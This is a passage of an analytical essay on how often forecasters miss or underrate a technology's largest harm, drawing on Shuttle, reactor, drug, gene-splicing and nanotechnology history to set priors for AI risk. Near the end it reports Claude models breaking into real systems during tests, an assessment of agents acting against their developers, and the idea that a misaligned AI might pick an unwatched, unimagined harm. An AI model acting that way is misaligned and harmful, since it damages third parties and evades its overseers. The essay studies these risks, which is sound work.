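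This objection applies less to a prior on unlisted harm, because that prior concerns a more ordinary event. No technology has caused human extinction, but every technology has had a largest harm, which forecasters either listed or didn't. That gives us many past cases to count, but they may not be alike. Magnus doubts that episodes in the history of science form a uniform class, because the reasons scientists overlook alternatives vary so much between fields. If he is right, finding that 90% of past cases went one way would not make 90% the right figure for the next case. Fuel additives, refrigerants and AI may not form a uniform class either.

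Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, but the record of similar models can provide some evidence. One example is the comparison of the 1975 reactor study with later core melts.

An analyst who refuses every reference class still has a prior. Adding up the listed risks and reporting the sum as the total gives unlisted risks a probability of zero. A government that prepares only for the listed harms is acting as if the rest were too unlikely to matter. Grant and Quiggin note that people cannot avoid making decisions, so they need some rule for making them. It is often sensible for a government to choose policies that would work well across a wide range of probabilities without settling on one, but somebody still has to decide how wide the range should be, and capping it at 1% is a strong claim about what is missing from the list.

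This reply shows only that zero is not a neutral choice. It doesn't show that a historical miss rate is a good prior, and an implicit prior can be too high as easily as too low. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a policymaker who acts on a number should be able to explain it. "Forecasters missed the main harm of 20% of past technologies" is a poor explanation if AI's forecasters work in a completely different way. An explanation based on the causes of those misses is easier to check.

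### A test for each cause

Medical research shows how doubts about old cases can apply to new ones. Ruhmkorff describes John Ioannidis's work on why later research so often contradicted published medical findings. Ioannidis identified causes including small samples, a lack of randomisation and journals' preference for certain results. A new study with a small sample and no randomisation therefore deserves some distrust whatever disease it concerns, while a large randomised trial deserves less, even if earlier studies of the same disease were bad. Ruhmkorff thinks someone could examine overlooked scientific theories in this way, though it would be an enormous job.

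For harms, we can test this by writing down why forecasters missed each past harm, then asking whether the same cause is still present among the people assessing AI. The cases so far suggest some causes to check first.

| Cause of past failures | Example | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet had the science to recognise the harm | CFCs and the ozone layer | Which kinds of damage can nobody yet detect or measure? |
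| Analysts did not cover the relevant human behaviour | The operators' actions at Chernobyl | Do forecasters study what people really do with AI? |
| The study was too short | Leaded petrol in 1926 | How long have researchers followed the people affected? |
| The makers paid for the research | Leaded petrol after 1926 | Who pays, and can they stop a study they dislike? |
| Reviewers preferred familiar ideas | Research grants | Can someone get funding to study a harm that colleagues find far-fetched? |

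The causes of past failures don't all bear on the same prior. A short study and industry funding help explain why people underrated leaded petrol, so they matter most when estimating how badly a list ranks its entries. For a prior on *unlisted* harm, the relevant causes are those that kept a harm off the list altogether, such as the missing science in the case of CFCs.

A tester who finds that a cause of a past failure has gone also has to ask whether forecasters would have listed the harm without that cause. Suppose the makers of CFCs had hired a team to look for dangers before the launch. The team would probably still have missed the damage to the ozone layer, because the science needed to predict it did not yet exist. So even if AI has many people looking for harms, CFCs should stay in the count unless those people also have the science they need.

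In the earlier hypothetical sample, nobody had warned of the dominant harm of 4 technologies out of 20. Suppose two of those harms were missed only because nobody looked, and the other two because the science did not exist. If people are now searching properly for AI's harms but the science has similar gaps, the comparable miss rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. If a cause has weakened without disappearing, each miss it produced should get a chosen weight between 0 and 1.

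Past failures to foresee harm that nobody can explain should count in full. Ruhmkorff warns that anyone who doubts that scientists can think of every alternative should also doubt an attempt to identify every reason they fail. The tester should also look for causes of failure that are new with AI, since a count of older technologies can't include them.

Setting up an institute or a budget to deal with a cause of past failures doesn't show that the cause is gone. Stanford's dispute with the realists shows that a field can gain people and money while its incentives get worse. A record of finding large harms in time is better evidence that a search works. The claim that past forecasters failed only because nobody was looking can be tested against earlier technologies whose harms people did look for.

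## How earlier deliberate searches for harm turned out

Governments have paid people to look for the dangers of rockets, nuclear reactors, gene splicing and nanotechnology, and drug companies are legally required to do the same for new medicines. People in these fields have still missed quite a lot of harms, which suggests that past forecasters didn't miss harms only because nobody was looking. In several of the best-documented cases, though, somebody had already listed the harm and the people in charge had ranked it too low.

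### Rockets and reactors

The best numbers come from the NASA study by Benjamin and colleagues, who wanted to know how much extra risk engineers should allow for once they have added up every scenario they know about. They express this allowance as a *margin ratio*, the risk from unknown and underrated causes divided by the risk from known causes. If K is the total risk divided by the known risk, then

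margin ratio = K − 1, and completeness factor = 1 / K.

A system whose real risk is five times the calculated figure has a margin ratio of 4 and a completeness factor of 20%.

Benjamin and colleagues' most detailed case is the Space Shuttle. Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 and Columbia during re-entry in 2003, and NASA's last risk model of the Shuttle included what engineers had learned from both accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used that model to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have shown at the time. They kept the model but changed the probabilities of the two scenarios behind the accidents, debris strikes and booster failure, to the much lower values that analysts gave them at the end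 of the programme. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times what such a PRA would have shown. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times.

The factor of five compares a hindsight estimate with a lower figure that nobody had calculated in 1986. The actual assessments varied far more. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgment to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. In 1983 another firm, which relied more on failure data, got about 1 in 35. Compared with 1 in 12, the 1982 range was too low by a factor of roughly 80 to 800, and the 1983 figure by a factor of three. As late as 1998, an unpublished analysis gave 1 in 234. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

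Launch vehicles in general have a longer record. Benjamin and colleagues list 19 systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them flew at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up their first five flights failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches was about 7%. This comparison is slightly unfair because the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets made 1,573 of the launches, so they dominate the long-run rate but barely affect the early one. Giving each system equal weight and leaving its first five flights out of the later rate still shows a threefold drop in failures, from 27% to about 9%.

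The share of early failures that came from risks engineers had missed or misjudged varied by rocket. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, which Soviet engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times the known risk for the American Atlas, which was built under less pressure. For Delta, the two were roughly equal. Its designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of ten launches in its first year, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

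For reactors, K is about 4, based on the Reactor Safety Study's prediction and the later record. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so Benjamin and colleagues suggest that K may initially have been as high as 10. If the true rate had been the predicted 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%. That is decent evidence that the prediction was too low, but a 95% confidence interval for K runs from about 0.8 to 12. The estimate of 10 is also inflated because it counts reactor-years only until soon after the second accident.

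From these cases, along with data on military equipment and human error, they drew up a guide for new systems.

| Margin ratio | Completeness factor | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | At least 125 flights or other cycles of operation, and risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 50% | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta |
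| About 2 | 33% | New technology with moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, and fairly hierarchical management; or new technology with significant time pressure, but safety first and inclusive management | Atlas; the Shuttle, if it had flown with the improvements made after Columbia |
| About 4 | 20% | Significant time pressure, new technology or tightly linked parts, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle; reactors and human error |
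| Up to 9 | 10% | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond what the designers knew | Soyuz and Molniya |

The guide calls 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. It assumes that analysts have done a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and that the results are consistent with those for similar systems with a long record.

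### How far to trust the ratios

Each of the higher ratios depends mainly on one rocket or spacecraft, and the conditions mostly get worse together. The guide therefore can't show whether hurry, new technology or hierarchical management does the most damage. Delta's margin ratio of 1 also doesn't quite fit, since it should be 0 if Delta's total and known risks were about equal.

A more serious doubt concerns reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as it matures. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of this growth to the removal of unknown and underrated risks, and a smaller part to better design and manufacture. In effect they calculate

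K = (initial failure rate / mature failure rate) / (improvement in known risks).

In one old set of data, hydro-mechanical devices initially failed at up to 12 times their mature rate. Benjamin and colleagues assume that better technology explains a factor of 2, as it roughly did for the Shuttle, which leaves K at 6. If it explained a factor of 4, K would be 3. People also get better at building and operating a machine with practice, even if they discover nothing they had overlooked.

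Most of the launch programmes had no PRA, so there was no calculated risk to compare with the failures. Soviet engineers working to a Cold War deadline may have known about some faults and launched anyway. The method would count those faults as unknown or underrated, and so make K too high.

Other errors make K too low. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019; Dezfuli also worked on the NASA study) questions whether a system steadily loses its unknown risks as it matures. Engineers may be unable to remove a fault completely, and every repair can introduce a new one. A mature system may therefore still contain unknown risks, which the method would treat as known.

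The Shuttle shows how this can happen. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply the foam insulation on the Shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk to the crew rose by about 80%. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the accidents had exposed its main causes. Flying more often reduced the risk only when somebody found the problem and fixed it, so the smooth curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, in which risk halves about every 40 flights, describes that history poorly.

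The ratio also depends on what analysts agree to leave out. *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements* (Guarro, 2014) compares predictions for the Titan IV rocket with its 39 flights. The published design figures implied that the rocket, without its upper stage, would fail once in 400 launches. It failed twice in 39, about 20 times the predicted rate. With the Centaur upper stage, the failure rate was nearly 10 times the prediction.

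By convention, those predictions covered only random failures of parts and excluded mistakes in design and assembly. Guarro examined the causes of American launch failures from 1957 to early 2011 and found many design, workmanship and process errors, but no failures known to have come from a random fault in a part. The engineers knew that people make mistakes, but they had left the main cause of failure out of the calculation, so we can learn little from this huge gap about failures nobody could imagine. Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying their ratios to a limited assessment for the same reason.

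Multiplying the known risk by a ratio, instead of adding a fixed amount, makes sense if reducing known risks also reduces unknown ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that precautions often work against dangers nobody had in mind. After the Columbia disaster, for example, NASA photographed the orbiter in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. A narrow repair to one part offers no such protection, so the known risk falls, the unknown risk stays the same, and the ratio of unknown to known risk rises.

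A margin ratio of 4 would be only a rough figure to apply to AI. It comes from a few engineering programmes, and 1 and 9 are both quite possible. The ratio also combines unknown risks with underrated ones, and for the Shuttle nearly all of it came from the underrated ones.

### The Shuttle's dangers were already on the list

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) classes both Shuttle accidents as "underappreciated", meaning that people misjudged the likelihood or severity of a danger because they didn't understand it well enough. Benjamin and colleagues agree, and think testing had removed most of the *unknown* risks before the first flight, partly because much of the technology was mature.

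Challenger's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed the joints opening under pressure, although the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected them to close. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". A Marshall memo of January 1978 warned of leaks of hot gas and "resulting catastrophic failure".

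In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center revised its list of critical items to say that the joint in the shuttle's solid rocket booster had no dependable backup seal. The entry explicitly listed loss of the mission, vehicle and crew as the effect of a failure. In March 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a backup. Michael Weeks, who approved the waiver, later told the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that people had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

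The managers had underrated the danger, but Ray and the colleagues who agreed with him had not, so from their side it was unheeded. Someone coding the case strictly might still object that the 1982 entry didn't mention cold weather. Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, and the analysis of the backup seal in 1982 and 1983 had ignored how temperature affects the rubber. But Thiokol's engineers did raise the cold in a teleconference the night before the launch. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, no one had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call.

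Columbia's case is similar. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the original design rules forbade the fuel tank from shedding debris because the orbiter's heat shield was fragile. Debris damage on the first flight forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles. Photographs showed foam coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. As orbiters kept returning safely, engineers and managers began to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off three months before Columbia's last launch, managers asked for an explanation but let the deadline slip until after Columbia flew.

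More brainstorming would not have helped much with either danger, because both were already on record. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend investigating every anomaly as a possible warning, even if it seems harmless. They doubt that better procedures alone can remove the risk of early flights, because relying on procedures to find every failure did not work in past programmes.

The Shuttle may not be a good test of deliberate anticipation. NASA had engineers looking for faults, but *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* notes that the agency designed the Shuttle without mathematical risk analysis, trusting that good engineering would make it safe. NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment of the Shuttle came in 1995 and covered only part of the system. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones blames the lack of such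 analysis for the Shuttle accidents. Managers of the earlier Apollo programme had stopped it because the results were so alarming.

Jones may be right that a probabilistic risk assessment would have led to a safer design. But the Apollo analysis had estimated the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at under 5%, and six of the seven crews that set out to land did so and came back. An assessment that overestimates the dangers this badly may persuade managers to stop asking for such assessments.

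### Medicines

Drug companies must test a new medicine for harm, first on animals and then on people, before they can sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of safety problems found after approval. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years and counted 123 safety events: three withdrawals from the market, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious label warning), and 59 FDA safety communications (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017). These events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32% (WTVR, *Nearly a third of FDA-approved drugs had problems, study finds*, 2017). The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, 2017).

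These totals classify the events by what the company or the FDA did, not by whether anyone had foreseen the harm, so we can't tell from them how many were new kinds of harm. The 71 drugs are an upper limit, and the true number is probably much lower, since a warning may concern a recognised side effect that is only more common or more severe than doctors had thought.

The three withdrawn drugs show how differently such cases can be coded:

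- **Bextra**, a painkiller, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes and could cause severe skin reactions. A trial of a related drug, Vioxx, had already shown extra heart attacks before the FDA approved Bextra, so the heart risk looks underrated.
- **Raptiva** treated psoriasis by suppressing part of the immune system, and a few patients developed a rare brain infection. Doctors expected infections from a drug of this kind. Whether they had listed this one depends on how specific the list has to be.
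- **Zelnorm**, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, is the best candidate for an unconceived harm. When its maker pooled 29 trials, 13 of about 11,600 patients on the drug had had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 1 of about 7,000 on a placebo. Even this may have been partly a false alarm, and in 2019 the FDA allowed the drug back for some patients.

Zelnorm also shows why a careful search can fail. Trials can be too small or too short to reveal a harm, and thinking harder about possible harms doesn't solve that. If a harm strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that a trial of n patients has no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n is at least about 3/p. A trial of 3,000 people can therefore easily miss a harm that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000, even if that harm never occurs without the drug. Heart attacks do occur without the drug, so detecting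 a small increase takes many more patients. As The Hospitalist explains, uncommon or slow harms may appear only after many more people have used a drug for longer.

Downing and colleagues studied only approved drugs, so the 32% isn't the rate at which trials miss serious dangers. When a trial reveals a serious danger and the company abandons the drug, the search has worked, but that drug never enters the sample. A later safety event also may not be a drug's largest harm. Only 3 of the 222 drugs, or 1.4%, left the market for safety reasons.

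Events were more common for drugs that received accelerated approval or that the FDA approved close to its deadline. This resembles the effect of time pressure in the NASA study, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious illnesses, and those drugs might have had more problems anyway.

### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to do this with a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents, using bacteria related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. These included giving bacteria new toxins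 or antibiotic resistance, and working with tumour viruses.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that looked riskier. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years.

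The epidemics the scientists had feared did not happen. In 2008 Berg wrote that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since had endangered public health. For most of the work, this is better explained by the danger having been small to begin with than by the precautions. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria proved far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The rules then became much looser and biologists did vastly more experiments, but the epidemics still didn't come. If the precautions had been preventing them, relaxing the rules should have made a difference.

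This doesn't show that the fear was foolish. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox, hoping to make a contraceptive for mice, and had accidentally produced a virus that killed many vaccinated mice. And even after a million safe experiments, the risk per experiment could be as high as about 3 in a million, which might be too high if the result could be a pandemic.

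Most of the harms Asilomar missed were outside the questions its organisers had chosen to discuss. The organisers knew about biological weapons and gene therapy but deliberately left both out. The Soviet Union was then building up a secret weapons programme that would use gene splicing to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1999 an 18-year-old American, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial after his immune system reacted violently to the virus that carried the gene.

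From 1996, American farmers planted crops genetically engineered to resist the weedkiller glyphosate. They sprayed so much glyphosate that weeds resistant to it became a widespread and expensive problem. This harm was unlisted in 1975, when a discussion of laboratory safety did not cover it. By the 1990s critics had warned of it, but it was still underrated, and scientists at Monsanto, which sold the crops, had argued that it was unlikely.

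It isn't clear which of these, if any, is the largest harm from gene splicing so far. The case gives some support to looking for harms deliberately, since the biologists looked early and no large laboratory disaster followed. But they were looking for laboratory accidents, and the technology later spread beyond laboratories.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of billionths of a metre. The best-known early fear was "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed all living things. The more practical worry was that people would inhale very small particles. Carbon nanotubes attracted particular attention because some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. The United States launched a national research programme in 2000, and a 2003 law required it to study the social and environmental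 consequences. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering played down grey goo, but recommended avoiding the release of manufactured nanoparticles as far as possible until more was known.

The search found a danger in 2008, when researchers in Edinburgh and elsewhere reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as asbestos. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and American safety officials recommended a very low limit on nanotubes in workplace air. Researchers and officials had therefore listed the danger, tested it and begun to control it while relatively few people were exposed. Governments acted on asbestos only after millions of workers had breathed the fibres.

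There has been no known disaster, but it is too early to say that the precautions worked. Asbestos cancers often appear 30 or 40 years after exposure, and hardly anyone was making nanotubes in quantity before the 2000s. The absence of cases so far could mean that the precautions worked, that the danger was small, or that the cancers have yet to develop.

The reports of people falling ill are hard to interpret. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany had breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which turned out to contain no nanoparticles. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven workers with lung damage, two of whom died, after exposure to fumes containing nanoparticles in a badly ventilated workshop. Other scientists doubted that the particles caused the damage. So far nanotechnology has no obvious dominant harm to check against the early lists. A count of misses should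 leave it out for now, because recording it as a success would assume that no worse harm will appear.

### The fields compared

People who searched for harms from rockets, reactors and medicines already knew what kinds of disaster to look for, such as a rocket exploding, a reactor core melting or a drug damaging the heart. They sometimes missed a route to the disaster or misjudged how likely it was. The NASA ratios are therefore only weak evidence about how often the dominant harm is of a kind nobody has listed. Biologists in 1975 and the early critics of nanotechnology had to ask the more open question of what kinds of harm were possible at all, but their cases have the least data and the least agreement about which harm was largest.

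Still, deliberate searches seem to be better at identifying dangers than at getting people to rank them properly or act on them. If so, forecasters should assume a lower rate of unconceived harms than the historical one for a technology that has been seriously searched, but they should be much more reluctant to lower the rate of underrated harms. How far to go is a judgment, because five or six fields chosen for their well-known histories are not a random sample.

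| Field | Type of search | Outcome | How the failures escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Testing and a list of critical items, but no PRA during design | Two crews lost in 135 flights | Underrated by managers; warnings from some engineers unheeded |
| Launch vehicles in general | Testing, usually without a PRA | 28% of early launches failed, against about 7% over the long run | Mostly design and process errors in the American record; the split between unconceived and underrated is unknown |
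| Nuclear reactors | Full PRA from 1975 | Three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate | Chernobyl was nearest to unconceived; Three Mile Island was underrated, because analysts had listed a loss of cooling but not the poor instruments behind it; Fukushima was a known risk |
| Medicines | Compulsory trials, then monitoring after approval | Later safety events for 71 of 222 drugs; three withdrawn | Unknown for most; the three withdrawals include underrated harms and perhaps one unconceived harm |
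| Gene splicing | Voluntary pause, conference and laboratory rules | No epidemic from laboratory work; harms in medicine and farming | Weapons and gene therapy deliberately left out; resistant weeds unlisted in 1975 and later underrated |
| Nanotechnology | Safety research alongside development | No known disaster, but slow harms may not have appeared yet | Too early to code |

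## Whether today's scrutiny of AI closes the gap

The first warnings about AI came decades before the technology. By contrast, William Clark warned about leaded petrol four months before it went on sale, and NASA had flown the Shuttle for 14 years before it produced its own probabilistic risk assessment. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine clever enough to design better machines would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

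### The case that history overstates the problem

If forecasters missed earlier harms because nobody was looking, those misses are weak evidence about a technology that many people are examining. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical research. His estimate for 2022 was about 400.

These people also pool what they find. In 2024 Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT combined 43 published lists of AI risks and sorted the risks into 23 kinds. The average list covered 34% of these kinds and none covered more than about 70%, so every list missed kinds that others included. The team later added a 24th kind, risks from AI agents interacting with one another, which suggests that the combined list had gaps too.

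AI companies also test their models before release, for example to see whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and some let outsiders check their conclusions. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment, which examined the risk of AI agents working inside those companies acting against their developers' intentions.

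Outside review has already helped uncover an AI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth only because, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But this scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it is good evidence about incidents involving internet access and much weaker evidence about other kinds.

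Anthropic comes close to arguing that scrutiny is enough, at least for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its case on misalignment in the *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", a threat model being an account of how a harm could come about. The claim is not that the company has thought of every way AI could do harm.

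The scrutiny AI now receives is a good reason to give less weight to past harms that were missed only because nobody had looked for them, but not to harms like those from CFCs, where the science needed to foresee them did not yet exist.

To count as foresight, the early warnings also have to match the harm that ends up mattering most. Turing, Wiener and Good all worried about people losing control of machines. If that turns out to be AI's dominant harm, they will have foreseen it very early. Otherwise, whether anyone listed the dominant harm will depend on the newer research.

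### How much organised searching finds

One popular way to look for problems is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who developed it, wrote in 2007 that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

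Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave fuller and more concrete explanations of events that were certain. Moving an event from the future to the past made little difference by itself. The researchers counted and classified the explanations but did not test whether they were correct. The study is therefore evidence only that people think of more reasons when told that a failure has happened than when told that it might happen, and some of the extra reasons may be useless.

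In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than a critique or a list of pros and cons did. That could help an overconfident company, but it doesn't show whether the participants found the plan's worst flaw.

To measure what share of hazards a search finds, researchers need an independent estimate of the total. Gregory Carter and Simon Smith tried this in 2006 for three British construction projects, using the documents in which builders describe how they will do a job safely. They estimated that planners had identified at most 90% of the hazards on a nuclear project, 73% on a railway project and 67% on one that combined railway and general construction. The hazards of building work are mostly familiar, so a search for the hazards of a new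 technology would probably find a smaller share.

Another approach is to run two searches and see how much their results overlap. In 2014 Henry Potts and colleagues compared two formal methods for finding hazards at a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. Two workshops held on the same day, one for each method, found 61 and 72 hazards. Fewer than half of the hazards on either list appeared on the other. The lists also had little overlap with the hazards that the clinic already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

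Ecologists use this sort of overlap to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. If one search finds n₁ hazards, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

The two workshops found 61 and 72 hazards. If 30 of these appeared on both lists, the most that "fewer than half" allows, the estimated total is about 146, and the 103 different hazards the workshops found are about 70% of it. If the overlap was smaller, they found a smaller share.

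This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is likely. People from the same clinic will tend to notice the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. But two workshops may describe one hazard in different words, which reduces the overlap. AI researchers could still learn from asking two groups to list harms without seeing each other's work. A small overlap would strongly suggest that many harms were missing, but a large one would be weaker evidence that few were missing, because the groups might share a blind spot.

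These studies suggest that organised search finds many hazards, and that a second method often finds some that the first missed. But they count hazards, and a search that finds 70% of them doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of finding the largest. Large hazards may be easier to spot because they can show up in more ways, or harder if people have already taken precautions against the obvious ones.

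### Alternating stories and estimates

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to keep the search going, starting from a practice in terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the scenario specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out who would claim and for how much.

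For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely it is over some period and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for events that have happened, publish the result and write another story. Each round should describe at least one event that no one had imagined before.

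In the model, each risk *k* has a rate λₖ, the expected number of events a year, and an average loss ξₖ, so its expected cost is λₖξₖ a year. An analyst who skips the exercise might still notice some imagined risks by chance. If πₖ is the probability that she notices risk *k*, her estimate of the total differs from the agency's by

Σ (πₖ − 1) λₖξₖ,

which is negative unless she notices everything. Suppose the agency has imagined one disaster with a rate of 0.01 a year and a loss of $200 billion. Its expected cost is $2 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of noticing it will, on average, come out $1.5 billion too low.

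This is nearly true by definition, but Carpenter and colleagues also prove some less obvious results. An analyst who skips the exercise underestimates how widely losses could vary. Errors by the underwriters reduce the advantage of taking part. If other people would gradually have thought of the scenarios anyway, the exercise helps most in its early rounds. It is worth continuing as long as the next round's benefits exceed its costs.

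The proofs assume that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and that the analyst who skips the exercise can't produce a better estimate than the people who do it. Any of these assumptions could fail in practice. An office might lose interest in old scenarios, and underwriters across the profession could all err in the same direction, particularly when no real disaster has occurred to correct them.

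For a prior on unlisted harm, the most important assumption is about the events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues take the size of this group as given, and both analysts miss these events, so the events cancel out of the comparison. The model therefore shows that writing scenarios is better than relying on past events alone, but not whether a thousand scenarios would cut the unimagined risk by half or by 1%. New uses of AI may also add events to this group while the agency removes others.

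Carpenter and colleagues warn that someone who has spent years writing scenarios may come to think that few risks remain unimagined, while a naive analyst might assume that the unimagined risk is very large. The naive analyst could be nearer the truth. They add that a misaligned AI system might choose a harm people had not imagined, because nobody would be watching for it, and they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. If agencies did so, the published lists would omit some harms that somebody had already thought of.

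Keeping the underwriters separate from the people who write the stories seems useful even if the remainder never shrinks much, because it leaves the underwriters freer to decide that a frightening story is very unlikely. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein warn in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that merely discussing a rare hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. They give the example of gene splicing, where leading scientists soon regretted having drawn public attention to remote dangers. A programme that rewarded only vivid stories could therefore add risks to the list while making its estimates less accurate.

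### Many researchers looking in the same places

How much a bigger field helps depends on how differently its members think. Suppose each research team has a 20% chance of finding any given harm. If the teams' chances are independent, ten teams will all miss it about 11% of the time. But suppose harms come in two equally common kinds, one that each team has a 40% chance of finding and one that no team can find. Each team still finds 20% of harms on average, but ten teams will miss slightly more than half of them, and a thousand teams would still miss half.

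| Teams | Share missed if every harm is equally easy to find | Share missed if half the harms are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

Nobody knows which column is closer to AI, but there is some evidence that research is crowding into a few topics. In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues reviewed 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release. They focused less on problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias, and there were large gaps in research on medicine, finance and addictive features. All these topics are already on somebody's list, so the gaps tell us more about underrated harms than about unlisted ones. But they also mean that fewer researchers are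 watching the places where a new kind of harm might first appear.

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, make a related complaint that technical researchers concentrate on harms from system errors and overlook wider social effects. They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs offering a chatbot to veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor. Engineers would test whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. People who know the department might worry that managers will cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut face-to-face services, a risk that testing the chatbot's answers would not reveal.

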